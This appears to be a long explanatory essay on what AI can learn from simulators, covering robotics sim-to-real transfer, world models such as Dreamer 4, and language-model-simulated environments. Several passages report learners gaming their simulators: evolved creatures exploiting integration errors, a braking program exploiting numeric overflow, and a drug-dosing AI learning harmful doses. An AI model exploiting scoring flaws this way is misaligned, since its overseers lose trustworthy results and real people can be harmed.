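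A patient who takes 100 milligrams a day gains 2 milligrams of toxin a day. It builds up until the body clears as much as it gains, which happens when

0.1 × T = 2, so T = 20 milligrams

If damage starts at 50 milligrams of toxin, patients can safely take up to 250 milligrams of the drug a day. But in the simulator, higher doses shrink the tumor faster and never hurt anyone. An AI that trained there would learn to give the highest dose it could. If that were 1,000 milligrams a day, the toxin in a real patient would pass 50 milligrams on the third day and keep rising towards 200.

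More practice would not help, because the AI could treat another million simulated patients and all of them would do well. It might wonder whether the drug has a toxic by-product, especially if it has read about other drugs, but it can't find out from the simulator. The programmer didn't know about the enzyme and would have written the same program if the enzyme did not exist, so nothing the AI observes there is evidence for or against a by-product.

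Paracetamol, a common painkiller, has a real side reaction like this one. The liver turns a small part of each dose into a toxic by-product, which does no harm at normal doses but can destroy the liver after an overdose. Doctors first reported the damage in 1966, when the drug had been on sale for over a decade. Researchers had to study real livers to trace the damage to the by-product, which they did in 1973.

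However, a missing fact may still follow from rules the maker included. The programmer in this example listed the drug's reactions, so a reaction not on the list could not happen. A simulator that calculated the behavior of every atom from quantum mechanics would not need a list. If it included the enzyme's structure, the toxin would form in the simulation even if the programmer had never heard of the reaction, and an AI could discover the reaction the way AlphaZero discovered new ideas in chess.

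In practice, nobody can run such a simulator exactly. Storing the full quantum state of 300 particles with two possible states each can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an enzyme has thousands of atoms. Chemists use approximations instead, which can find some unknown reactions but miss others. So what an AI can learn from a simulator depends partly on how low-level the simulator's rules are. Simon was right that people can often leave out the lower levels, but here the programmer left out the detail that mattered.

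### Where do the rules come from?

The rules of chess fully define the game, so AlphaZero's simulator could reproduce it exactly without any data. Timothy B. Lee thinks people have drawn the wrong conclusion from AlphaZero's success. Chess programs kept improving long after they had overtaken every human, and some writers expect an AI to become superintelligent in a similar way, by practicing in simulations of the world. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI, Lee argues that a simulation cannot replace real-world data, because "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation".

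Lee is right about the rules, since every fact about the outside world that a simulator gets right, except by luck, came from somebody's observations. But some simulators need far more data than others. Astronomers can fit Newton's laws and the masses of the planets to a modest set of measurements, then simulate the solar system for millions of years, including arrangements of planets that nobody has seen. A simulator of the human body needs thousands of separate facts about enzymes, cells and organs, few of which anyone can derive from the others. An AI could therefore learn much more from a simulator of orbits than its makers had observed, but from a simulator of the body it might mostly learn the facts that people had put in, with the same gaps.

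Even the best simulators need checking against the world. In the 1840s, astronomers had excellent laws of motion, but their list of planets lacked Neptune. Calculation alone would never have revealed the mistake, which they discovered because Uranus was not where they had predicted. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used the difference to work out where an unseen planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune there on the first night they looked.

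Lee's readers disagreed about how much this limits a superintelligence. One reader of Understanding AI thought that only an AI with general intelligence could gather enough data to build a good simulator of the world, so the simulator would come too late to help create that AI. Another wrote that every successful AI system of the past 60 years had relied mainly on real-world data, which overlooks AlphaZero. A third expected a superintelligence to run faster and more accurate simulations than human engineers do, but still to need outside data. That reader and Lee differ mainly over how much better those simulations would be. If current simulations leave much of the existing data unused, a superintelligence could improve them a great deal before it needed more.

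The reader who thought a good simulator would arrive too late also suggested that one AI could simulate the world for another, like the game master in a role-playing game. The second AI could not learn facts that the first had wrong, but it could practice acting in different situations and think through the consequences of its actions.

The maker of the drug simulator could use this idea without knowing about the enzyme. Suppose the simulator gave each new drug a few invented side reactions, chosen at random, and let the AI order blood tests. An AI that always gave the highest dose would harm many of its simulated patients, so it would learn to start with a low dose and test for toxins before raising it. When it gave a real drug to a real patient, the same blood tests might reveal the side reaction that the simulator's maker had never heard of. The AI could still miss a toxin unlike any the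 maker had included, such as one that builds up in the liver and never reaches the blood.

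## What does an AI lose when it learns in a hand-built simulation instead of the real world?

Researchers can use robots to measure what a simulator gets wrong. After a robot practices hanging up mugs in a simulated kitchen, they can give it real mugs and count how many it drops. Many such robots practiced in simulators full of invented variations, the remedy that might have helped the drug simulator's patients.

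### How a simulator trains a robot

A physics simulator stores the position and speed of every object and repeatedly calculates what they will be a moment later. For a ball at height x with upward speed v, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus (2016), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, give two simple rules:

new height = x + vΔ

new speed = v − gΔ

Here Δ is the time between updates and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A robot simulator also calculates the forces in the joints and wherever objects touch, and draws what the robot's cameras would show. A neural network, called the policy, receives these pictures and chooses the next movement. The policy can learn by trial and error, with a reward when the mug is on its hook, or by imitating successful demonstrations. An ordinary planning program can often produce the demonstrations, because in a simulator it can look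 up exactly where everything is. A driving system can train the same way on simulated roads.

Producing experience in a simulator is fast and cheap. *InternData-A1* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that produces about 210 hours of robot experience a day on eight consumer graphics cards. Each demonstration costs less than a third of a cent, so all 630,000 in the dataset would have cost under $2,000. A simulator can also put a dropped mug back instantly, and nobody gets hurt when a simulated car hits a simulated pedestrian. It also provides exact labels, such as the distance to every object in a picture, which people would otherwise have to measure.

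A policy trained in a simulator usually does worse in the real world, a loss engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Real scenes may look different, objects may slide or bounce differently, and motors may respond late. Some of these errors come from not knowing enough about the objects, and others from shortcuts in the calculation. Davis and Marcus imagine dropping one compact disc flat onto another from a meter up. If the simulator's updates are more than a third of a millisecond apart, it may miss the collision and let the discs pass through each other. Simple rules like the two above also make a pendulum swing higher over time. With 100 updates a second, the swings of a one-meter pendulum grow by about 63% in ten seconds. A better updating rule prevents this, but all seven physics engines that researchers tested in 2007 gave obviously wrong answers to some simple problems.

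### How much can a small error cost?

The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a result in 1998, now called the simulation lemma, that limits how much a simulator's errors can matter. In a common version, the policy receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and a reward t steps in the future counts only γᵗ as much as one now, where γ is slightly less than 1. The most a policy can earn is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Suppose that in every state and for every action, the simulator's probability for any outcome is within ε of the real one. (This measure of error is the total variation distance.) Then, for any policy,

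|value in the simulator − value in reality| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

To see why, suppose the simulated and real robots start in the same state. At each step, they end up in different states with probability at most ε. At worst, one then earns the full reward forever and the other earns nothing, a difference of 1/(1 − γ). Adding up this risk over all future steps multiplies it by γ/(1 − γ), which gives the formula.

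For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001, or 9.9 out of a possible 100. So if a simulator is wrong by one part in a thousand at each step, its estimate of a policy's value can be off by almost a tenth of the maximum. For γ = 0.999, which makes the robot look about ten times further ahead, the bound is 999 out of 1,000, which is practically useless. The square in this bound and the H² in the bound for learning by imitation both arise because an early mistake can affect every later step.

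This is a worst case, but a robot could come close to it. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it takes along a ledge, with future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. In the simulator it never slips, so its value is 100. In reality it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling at each step, and it earns nothing after a fall. Its value is then 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. If it could climb back within ten steps, it would lose less than 1 in total. Most real errors are more like the recoverable fall, because the robot can recover from them and some of them cancel out.

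The lemma also isn't much use for certifying robots. If a simulator and reality each have one possible outcome, and a cup's position differs by a micrometer between them, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, although the robot would do equally well in both. The bound of 9.9 applies to evaluating a given policy. Training picks the policy that scores highest in the simulator, and that policy can fall short of the policy that is best in reality by up to twice that bound.

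### Learners that find the errors

Training searches for high scores, so it tends to find any error in the simulator that raises the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, includes several cases from programs that improve designs by random variation and selection. In one case from the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could swim. His simulator used the same simple kind of updating rule that makes a simulated pendulum swing higher and higher. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which made the rule's errors add up and pushed the creatures through the water at impossible speeds.

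In 1997, the researcher Feldt tried to evolve a program for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Almost at once, the search found solutions that seemed nearly perfect. They applied a force whose value was too large for the computer to store. The value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or pilot.

Neither error would show up in a test of ordinary swimming or braking. A simulator can therefore be very accurate on average and still mislead a learner, because the learner searches for the exceptions. An unexpected result in a physics simulator may come from a bug rather than from physics, and a learner that has only the simulator can't tell which. Chess doesn't have this problem, because any unexpected consequence of its rules is a fact about the game.

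A policy can also fail without exploiting any bug. In *SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra wrote programs for three household tasks, including hanging up a mug. The programs succeeded more than 95% of the time in simulation, but policies that learned by imitating them almost always failed on real robots. The programs often paused or changed speed for no reason, and handled objects outside the wrist camera's view. A program can do this if it can look up an object's position, but a policy that relies on cameras needs to see the object.

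### Variety instead of accuracy

One response is to measure the real robot and adjust the simulator to match. Another is domain randomization, which trains the policy in many inaccurate simulators instead of one accurate one. Each run uses random lighting, colors, weights, friction and motor strength, and the policy has to do well on average across runs. If the variations are wide enough, they include the conditions of the real world.

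Domain randomization goes back at least to 1997, when Nick Jakobi argued that adding enough random noise to a simulator would keep evolved robots from depending on its unreliable details. In 2016, Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine used only simulated images to train a drone to fly along real corridors. Josh Tobin and colleagues named the technique in 2017. They trained a network on crude simulated scenes with random colors and textures, and it could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters.

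The most famous result was OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's cube in 2019. Its training began in a single simulated setting, and the training software widened the range of variation each time the policy did well enough. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. On a real cube, it succeeded in 60% of attempts when the solution took 15 turns, but in only 20% when it took the maximum of 26. The hand had learned only to carry out the turns, which a conventional program chose, and the cube had sensors inside it. The hand also coped with conditions it had never met in the simulator, such as wearing a rubber glove.

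The hand's network had a memory, which can help a robot adapt to objects with different properties. Suppose a robot has to lift 300-gram containers between two fingers. Each finger must press with a force of at least mg/(2μ), where μ measures how well the surfaces grip. A slippery glass with μ = 0.2 needs 7.4 newtons. A rough paper cup with μ = 0.8 needs only 1.8 newtons and might crumple at 5, so no single force works for both. But a policy with a memory can start gently and tighten its grip if the container begins to slip. When the OpenAI team erased the network's memory in the middle of a run, the hand slowed down and then recovered, which suggests that the network was inferring the properties of the cube and hand during the run.

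As with the blood tests in the drug simulator, the robot learns how to find out the friction, so its simulator doesn't need the right value. But this works only for properties that somebody thought to vary.

Another approach is to generate behaviors in a simulator, then choose among them by testing them in the real world. In another of the anecdotes, researchers used simulated evolution to find thousands of ways for a six-legged robot to walk, including one on its elbows with its feet in the air. When the real robot broke a leg, it tried a few of these gaits and, in under two minutes, found one that worked.

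### Variety taken from the world

In domain randomization, people have to choose the ranges, which can take a lot of work. *SimScale* gives much of that work to AI agents. To simulate mugs, one agent searches the internet for pictures and dimensions and writes a program that generates mugs with different heights, widths and handles. A second agent looks for common kinds of mug that the program can't produce, and a third rejects impossible ones, such as mugs with detached handles. Other agents then adapt one human demonstration, recorded in the simulator, to each new shape.

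With 10 versions of each object and 1,000 demonstrations per task, the policies scored an average of 57.6% on real robots. With 160 versions and 16,000 demonstrations, they scored more than 96% on all three tasks, without any demonstrations on real robots. Even with a smaller set of simulated data, they did 30% better on average than policies trained on 60 real demonstrations per task, even though the real demonstrations included three of the five sets of test objects. Sixty demonstrations are very few, so this result mainly compares what each method can achieve with little human labor, rather than simulation and reality in general.

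Dai and colleagues also found that variety alone isn't enough. GPT-6-Astra produced objects that varied more by a standard measure, but many had shapes that no real mug would have. Policies trained on the *SimScale* objects, whose variety came from pictures of real mugs, did 41.5% better on average.

*MolmoB0T* (2026) challenges the common view that robots need at least some real practice. Its policies trained on up to 1.7 million simulated demonstrations in more than 200,000 simulated scenes. In 120 real trials of picking up and placing objects, the best-known version succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a leading model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data. The paper attributes the difference to the data, but most of it seems to come from the network design, because a version with the same simulated data and an older design succeeded only 46.5% of the time.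 The older design did do much better with the simulated data than it had with real data. Opening doors was harder, and the robot succeeded in only two of nine attempts, partly because of hardware faults.

Tian and colleagues trained a copy of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on 7,433 hours of simulated experience and compared it with the original, which had learned from real robots. After the same additional training, the two did about equally well on nine real tasks, including folding clothes and unscrewing bottle caps. For simple tasks such as sorting rubbish, 200 simulated demonstrations were about as useful as 200 real ones. For harder tasks, such as flipping a moving package, it took about 1,600 simulated demonstrations to match 200 real ones. At the team's prices, those 1,600 would cost less than five dollars, while a person has to steer a robot for hours to record 200 real demonstrations.

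Good results in one simulator do not guarantee good results outside it. The same team trained one copy of the model on RoboCasa, an older simulated dataset, and another on Agibot World, a real-world dataset. The two copies performed almost equally in simulated tests, scoring 50.0% and 52.5% on the easier setting. On two real tasks, the copy trained on RoboCasa succeeded 23% and 13% of the time, while the copy trained on Agibot World succeeded 53% and 57% of the time.

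Before these robots learned in a simulator, the parts of their networks that process images had been trained on huge numbers of real pictures. *MolmoB0T* froze that part of its network so that it wouldn't adapt to the simulator's graphics. The experiments show that a robot can learn some tasks without data from real robots, but not that it can learn them without any real data.

### How have Davis and Marcus's objections aged?

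Davis and Marcus wrote about programs that reason by running simulations, not robots that train in them. They thought simulation worked well for prediction when a program has complete information and a good theory of the physics, and the problem doesn't involve an extreme range of scales. Much everyday reasoning doesn't meet these conditions. If an airline loses a locked suitcase and it turns up three days later in another city, battered but still locked, nobody could simulate what happened to it. Yet anyone can tell that a shirt packed in it is still there, because things in a closed container stay inside. Similarly, someone standing under a tool balanced on a scaffold shouldn't feel safe just because it missed them in a few simulated falls.

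These examples still hold, but language models can now learn the rule about containers from text, so a robot that includes one doesn't have to get everything from physics. The paper's doubts about planning are less convincing now. Davis and Marcus thought it unrealistic to find plans by sampling from a vast space of possibilities. That is true of blind sampling, but a policy that learns from each attempt can apply what it has learned to cases it never sampled. They also pointed out that few simulation systems could infer an object's properties from its behavior, for example that something blown away by a gentle wind must be light. A policy with a memory can learn to do this by practicing with objects of many weights.

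*SimScale* reports that people usually had to decide what a simulation could leave out and notice when its results made no sense. In its system, AI agents do part of this work. That supports Davis and Marcus's view that simulation needs other kinds of reasoning around it, although they might not have expected AI to do so much of that reasoning so soon.

Their warnings about materials have held up best. They observed that hardly any physics engine could simulate a string that tangles, knots or frays. Tian and colleagues can now simulate pouring liquids and folding clothes, but they still list tying shoelaces and threading a needle as too difficult to simulate. An AI still needs real demonstrations to learn tasks that nobody can simulate well.

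### Mixing simulated and real practice

Many teams now train on simulated and real data together, which they call co-training. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that pushes a T-shaped block into position in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) added about 1,500 simulated demonstrations to 100 real ones. *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) tested a robot hand that turns objects between its fingers.

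| Task and real data | Success with real data only | Success with simulated data added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing a block, 10 real demonstrations | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Pushing a block, 50 real demonstrations | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| *Getting Out and Getting Back*, 100 real demonstrations | 52% | 86% |
| Turning objects in a hand, best result | 73.3% | 93.3% |

Simulated data helped most when real data was scarce. With 150 real demonstrations, Wei and colleagues' robot already succeeded in all 20 trials, so simulated data could not improve its success rate. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that adding simulated data improved performance by an average of 38%, even when the simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones. They tested a robot arm and a humanoid, each with 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task.

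Simulation can also make trial-and-error learning possible. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a policy that had learned only from real demonstrations made almost no progress in more than three million steps of simulated practice. It learned efficiently once it had also seen simulated demonstrations. Keeping real demonstrations in both stages of training improved its performance on the real robot. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that simulated data and recordings of people each improved a two-armed robot's performance, and that the gains had not leveled off at 500 examples of either.

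In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the gains leveled off, and only more real data raised the limit. *SimScale* reports steady gains up to 16,000 demonstrations per task. The results may differ because *SimScale* kept adding new shapes, while Wei's team kept adding examples of the same block with the same physics. Once a policy has learned all it can from an inaccurate model of sliding, more examples from that model won't correct its remaining errors.

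Wei and colleagues also found that policies did worse when the simulated pictures were perfect copies of the real ones. The simulated block stopped as soon as the robot stopped pushing, which a real block may not do, so the two worlds required slightly different movements. A policy that couldn't tell them apart had to compromise between them. The best policies learned to recognize which world they were in, and giving them this information directly improved their performance. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) similarly concluded that co-training works best when a network represents the two worlds similarly enough to share what it learns between them, but differently enough to tell them apart.

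### Large fleets and rare accidents

The alternative is to collect real data on a much larger scale. In 2025, π0.5 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, and it improved as its training covered more homes, up to about 100. Later that year, the company Generalist reported training on 270,000 hours of real manipulation and said that errors fell predictably as the data grew. A hundred machines like Tian and colleagues' could simulate that many hours in about 13 days, but those hours would contain only what the simulator can represent, leaving out things found in real homes, such as shoelaces.

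Self-driving companies have far more real data than robotics companies, but they still rely on simulation. By 2020, Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation. One reason is that the most important events are rare. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal crash per 80 million miles, so even a large record of real driving contains few examples of what to do just before one. In a simulator, engineers can take an ordinary recorded scene and have another car cut in.

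Waymo's researchers showed in 2018 why real examples of good driving may not be enough. A network they trained to imitate 30 million examples of human driving still handled some situations badly. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the network had seen few examples of how to get back. The researchers created such examples by shifting the car's recorded path, and also invented collisions for the network to learn to avoid.

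The largest gap between a driving simulator and real roads may be in how people behave, rather than in how tires grip. If a simulator replays a recording, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the AI does, so one may hit the AI's car from behind when it brakes. In 2025, Apple researchers trained a policy without recordings of people by having it share the road with copies of itself for 1.6 billion simulated kilometers. It then beat earlier systems on several benchmarks, including one based on recorded human traffic. That is impressive for a policy that had never seen a human drive, but it received the exact positions of other cars instead of camera images, and the tests were also simulations. A company would need a lot of real driving to find out what else the simulator left out.

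### Do substitutes hold capable models back?

Levine helped show that a drone could learn from simulated images alone, and he later co-founded Physical Intelligence, the company that makes π0.5. His essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025) argues against relying on substitutes for real data, such as simulations, videos of people and hand-held grippers. It compares them to sporks, which can be used as a spoon or a fork but aren't very good as either. Levine argues that a substitute helps only with behavior that works both in the substitute and in the real world, and only as long as the model doesn't treat the two as separate. A more capable model is better at telling them apart, so less of what it learns from the substitute carries over. Developers can hide the differences from the model, but that also removes information it could have used. Levine therefore wants substitutes to supplement real data rather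 than replace it.

One reader called this a tautology, since the real thing is obviously best to train on, and thought it more useful to ask how much of the real thing a learner needs. A tennis player, for example, can develop most of their skill in drills before moving on to real opponents. Levine replied that many readers had found the essay obvious, but about half of them thought it was obviously right and the other half thought it was obviously wrong.

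The experiments with the T-shaped block partly support Levine's argument, because hiding the differences between simulation and reality made the policy worse. But the best policies could tell simulation from reality and still benefited from simulated data, so recognizing a substitute doesn't have to stop a model from learning from it. These were small networks doing one task, though, and Levine's prediction is about what happens as models get more capable. Testing it would require giving models of very different sizes the same real data and measuring how much simulated data helps each one.

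*MolmoB0T* takes nearly the opposite view, that the main obstacle is a shortage of large, varied simulations rather than a gap between simulation and reality that nobody can close. Its results and *SimScale*'s show that Levine's warning is too strong for tasks such as moving objects or hanging up mugs, where a robot can be slightly wrong and still succeed. They are much weaker evidence about tasks that depend on exact contact. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Levine's company depends on real robot data, and Nvidia, which sells simulation software and the chips to run it, employs several of the researchers who favor simulation.

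In a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Levine why robots couldn't learn in simulators as pilots do. Levine answered that a pilot knows the goal is to fly a real plane full of passengers, whereas a model trained on both simulated and real data just learns them as two separate tasks. He was more optimistic about simulation for models with a strong foundation of real data, which he thought would be better at picking out what was useful in a simulation.

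Patel then asked whether a very advanced AI could use simulations to practice skills that nobody had, such as building a vast structure in space. Levine thought it could rehearse and compare plans, but that experience it made up for itself couldn't teach it more about the world. He expected the best simulators to be learned models, which may capture more fine detail than any programmer could write down. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), one type of policy succeeded 76.2% of the time when trained entirely in such a simulator and 73.6% when trained on real data. The simulator itself, however, first had to learn from the real world.

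## Can a simulator learned from data teach more than the data it was built from?

Programmers struggle to write rules for how a shoelace tangles, but a neural network might learn them from video. A learned simulator, or world model, is a network trained on recordings of an environment to predict what each action will lead to. It can generate new experience for an AI to practice on. The data processing inequality implies that nothing computed from the recordings alone can contain more information about the world than they do. But an AI might still learn to act better than the people in the recordings, just as AlphaZero learned to play chess far better than the people who gave it the rules.

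### Learning Minecraft without playing it

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recordings alone. To get a diamond, a player has to gather materials, make better and better tools, and dig deep underground. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of video of people playing (about 183 million frames at 20 frames a second), with a record of every action.

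Training had three phases. In the first, one network learned to compress each frame into a much shorter set of numbers, and another learned to predict these numbers for the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions. The second network learned by removing noise. The researchers mixed each true frame x₁ with random noise x₀,

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

and trained the network to recover x₁. When τ is close to 1, the frame is nearly intact and the job is easy. When τ is 0, the network receives pure noise and has to predict the whole frame from what came before. To simulate the game, it starts each new frame from noise, cleans it up in four steps, and adds the result to its history before predicting the next one.

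In the second phase, the network also learned to predict which action a player would take when pursuing a given task, such as making a stone pickaxe, and whether the task was complete. The event log that came with the recordings supplied the right answers for 20 such tasks.

The agent then practiced, starting each attempt from a moment in the recordings. It repeatedly chose an action, and the world model predicted the next frame. The part of the network trained to detect success supplied the rewards. Training made the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward than expected. It also penalized the agent for straying too far from how people play, which probably helped keep it out of situations where the world model had little data and might be badly wrong.

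Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 one-hour games of real Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. A version that had only imitated the recorded players did worse and took longer, especially on the harder steps. An agent built on Gemma 3, a model that Google had already trained on far more data, made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of games.

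Dreamer 4 did better than an agent that imitated people, though both learned from the same recordings, so practice must have got more out of them than imitation did. Its result is still poor by human standards, since an experienced player usually needs much less than an hour.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier Dreamer agent that learned by playing the real game. Every copy the team trained found diamonds within 100 million steps. When the agent's world model was wrong, playing the game corrected it, which recordings can't do.

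### What a world model can fill in

Most video on the internet comes without a record of anyone's actions, so Hafner and colleagues tested how many of their 2,541 hours of video needed one. They scored world models on a scale from 0%, for a model trained without any actions, to 100%, for a model trained with all of them. A model trained with actions for only 100 hours scored 85% on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another.

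They also removed the actions for the Nether and the End, two regions of Minecraft that look nothing like the rest of the game. The model still reached 76% and 80% there. It combined controls learned elsewhere with scenery from the Nether videos to predict what a key press would do in the Nether, though none of its recordings had shown this. When the team left out the Nether videos as well, the model predicted the Nether poorly. A world model can combine things that its data contain separately, but it can't supply scenery that is missing from the data.

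In another test, a person tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, while the network predicted the screen in real time, and completed 14 of them. In the larger version of Oasis, an earlier world model of Minecraft, only five were possible, partly because large structures appeared after the player placed a few blocks. But the memory of Dreamer 4's world model covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

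### Worlds that drift

A conventional game engine stores the position of every wall, but most world models have only the frames they have generated, so a mistake in one frame carries over into the next. Suppose the brightness of a scene should stay constant, but a model makes each frame 0.1% brighter than the last. Nobody could see the change from one frame to the next, but at 60 frames per second the picture would be about 2.7 times as bright as it should be after 17 seconds. The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) describes such compounding errors as a long-standing bottleneck.

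Developers now train models to resist drift, the build-up of errors over a long run. *AlayaWorld* (2026) trains its model on damaged histories and examples of the model's own past errors so that it learns to recover. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) presents LingBot-World-Infinity, which generates high-definition video at 60 frames per second. The paper calls the resulting world "drift-free" but acknowledges that over very long runs characters can change in appearance and the art style may shift. Characters and objects also sometimes pass through one another, because the model learned only from pixels and has no explicit representation of solid shapes.

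Short tests miss many of these failures. According to *WorldRoamBench* (2026), most benchmarks use clips of about 5 to 10 seconds, but a model may follow every command and still produce ruined images after hundreds of steps. *LongWM-Bench* (2026) lists 25 kinds of failure, including layouts that shift, actions with no consequences and changes that undo themselves. A gradual change in art style may not matter much for an AI in training. A wall it can walk through is worse, because the AI may learn to rely on doing so.

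Driving simulators have a related problem. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) warns that a driving world model may produce implausible vehicle motion in extreme maneuvers. These maneuvers are among the rare situations that engineers most need to simulate. A programmer can write an equation for tire grip that holds in a skid, but a network trained on few skids has to extrapolate.

The evidence from robotics is more encouraging. Hafner and colleagues trained their world model on videos of robots, and people could then steer the simulated robot to pick up objects, flip over a bowl and move a towel. The paper gives examples of this but no success rates. Firmer evidence comes from the robot policies that succeeded about as often after training in a learned simulator as after training on real data.

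### Language models that play the environment

A language model can act as the environment for agents that work through text, for example on web pages or in office software. Chen, Zhao and colleagues built such a system, DreamGym, in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025). Suppose an agent has to buy a blue shirt for under $30 and starts by searching for "blue shirt". The simulating model receives this action, the task, the history so far and a few similar steps from a store of past experience. It reasons in writing about what the search would lead to, then writes a simplified version of the next page. The model gives a reward of 1 if the agent ends up buying a suitable shirt, and 0 otherwise. It also writes new variations of the tasks that the agent completes about half the time, since the agent learns the most from those.

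Chen and colleagues compared this with practice in three real test environments: an online shop (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld) and realistic websites (WebArena). These are the average success rates of three small language models trained with the same algorithm:

| Practice | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80,000 real steps | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| Simulated steps only | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
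| Simulated steps, then 5,000 real ones | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

Simulated practice was about as good as real practice in the shop and somewhat worse for household tasks. It was better on WebArena, mainly because the real WebArena is slow and expensive to run and has no reliable way to reset a website after an agent changes something. Even the agents that practiced in simulation failed at most WebArena tasks. The table doesn't include the thousands of recorded real steps that the simulator had to learn from.

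*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) presents Simia, which uses the OpenAI model o4-mini as a simulator without further training. Given a description of the available tools and one example of a completed task, o4-mini made up each tool's response and decided at the end whether the agent had succeeded. On office tasks involving two applications, an agent with 7 billion parameters started at 57.8% and reached 60.8% after practicing with the real software and 64.7% after practicing with o4-mini. On tasks involving three applications, it started at 27.3% and reached 28.6% with the real software and 34.5% with o4-mini.

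Li and colleagues think the simulator did better because its feedback explained more. In one case, the real software returned only a short, fixed error message, while o4-mini generated feedback that the agent's plan overlapped with a lunch break. This suggests a simulator can teach better by being less realistic, but the evidence is one comparison with one small agent.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes language models trained as simulators on more than 10 million recorded interactions. Without extra instructions, even the largest was of little use for practice with software tools, and agents' scores on one test fell from 32.4% to 31.5% after practicing in it. The team then gave the simulator a summary of the real system's hidden state for each task and instructions about what should go wrong. This raised the score to 36.1%, and the score on another test from 21.5%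 to 33.8%. The summaries came from runs in real systems, so some of the improvement came from more real data.

For web search, the team had the simulator invent worlds, including one in which 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030. Its search results gave only part of each answer, so the agent had to open the pages to find the rest. In the first 60 training steps, an agent that practiced in these worlds scored 50.3 out of 100 on a test of real web searches, compared with 45.6 for one that practiced with a live search engine. The facts in these worlds were invented, so the agent must have learned how to search. But the harder exercises may have mattered more than the simulation, and a program that hid parts of real search results might have worked as well.

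### Does the simulator's knowledge limit the agent?

Suppose a language model correctly predicts what lies behind any door in a building but has never computed the route to the vault. If the route involves 30 choices between two doors, there are about a billion possible routes. An agent that practices with this model can find the right one, and will then have a skill that the model lacked. But if the model is wrong about a door on that route, the agent may learn a route that doesn't exist.

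Such mistakes are common. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading language models the complete current state of a small software system and the code of the tool an agent was using. The models nearly always left the state alone when the action should have changed nothing, but when it should have changed something, they got the new state right only 10% to 23% of the time. Better simulation is possible, because the models ran without extended reasoning and some of the changes depended on the clock time, which they could not know.

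The agent often can't notice these errors. For four of the models, at least half of the wrong states on more complicated steps came with exactly the right message to the agent. This is like a bank that confirms a transfer but never changes the balance. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by keeping a separate record of the state, so that a file deleted early on is still missing many steps later. When the researchers replayed an agent's actions in the real environment, those taken in this simulator were valid more often than those taken with an ordinary language model as the simulator.

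A simulator with more knowledge seems to train better agents. In the Qwen team's experiments, practice with its specialized simulator raised agents' scores on two tests by 4.3 and 7.1 points, while practice with a general-purpose model raised the first by 1.3 and lowered the second by 0.1. But the simulator doesn't have to be a stronger model than the agent. DreamGym's simulator and one of its agents started as the same 8-billion-parameter model. That agent reached 63.9% in the online shop, compared with 35.1% for a copy trained to imitate recorded sessions.

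However, an agent can't correct its simulator's factual errors from inside the simulation, as with the cancer drug. The Qwen team chose obviously fictional worlds partly because realistic but false search results could leave the agent with wrong beliefs about the real world. Li and colleagues similarly say that the example sessions their simulator generates are "bounded by the synthesizer's semantic correctness". Their agents performed well below o4-mini itself on the office tasks, so their experiments can't show whether an agent could overtake its simulator.

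### Copies of copies

The limit on what a simulator can teach could fall if simulators began to learn from other simulators. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before, the models first lose rare cases and eventually produce output with very little variety. They called this model collapse. Dreamer 4 avoided it because its world model learned only from real recordings.

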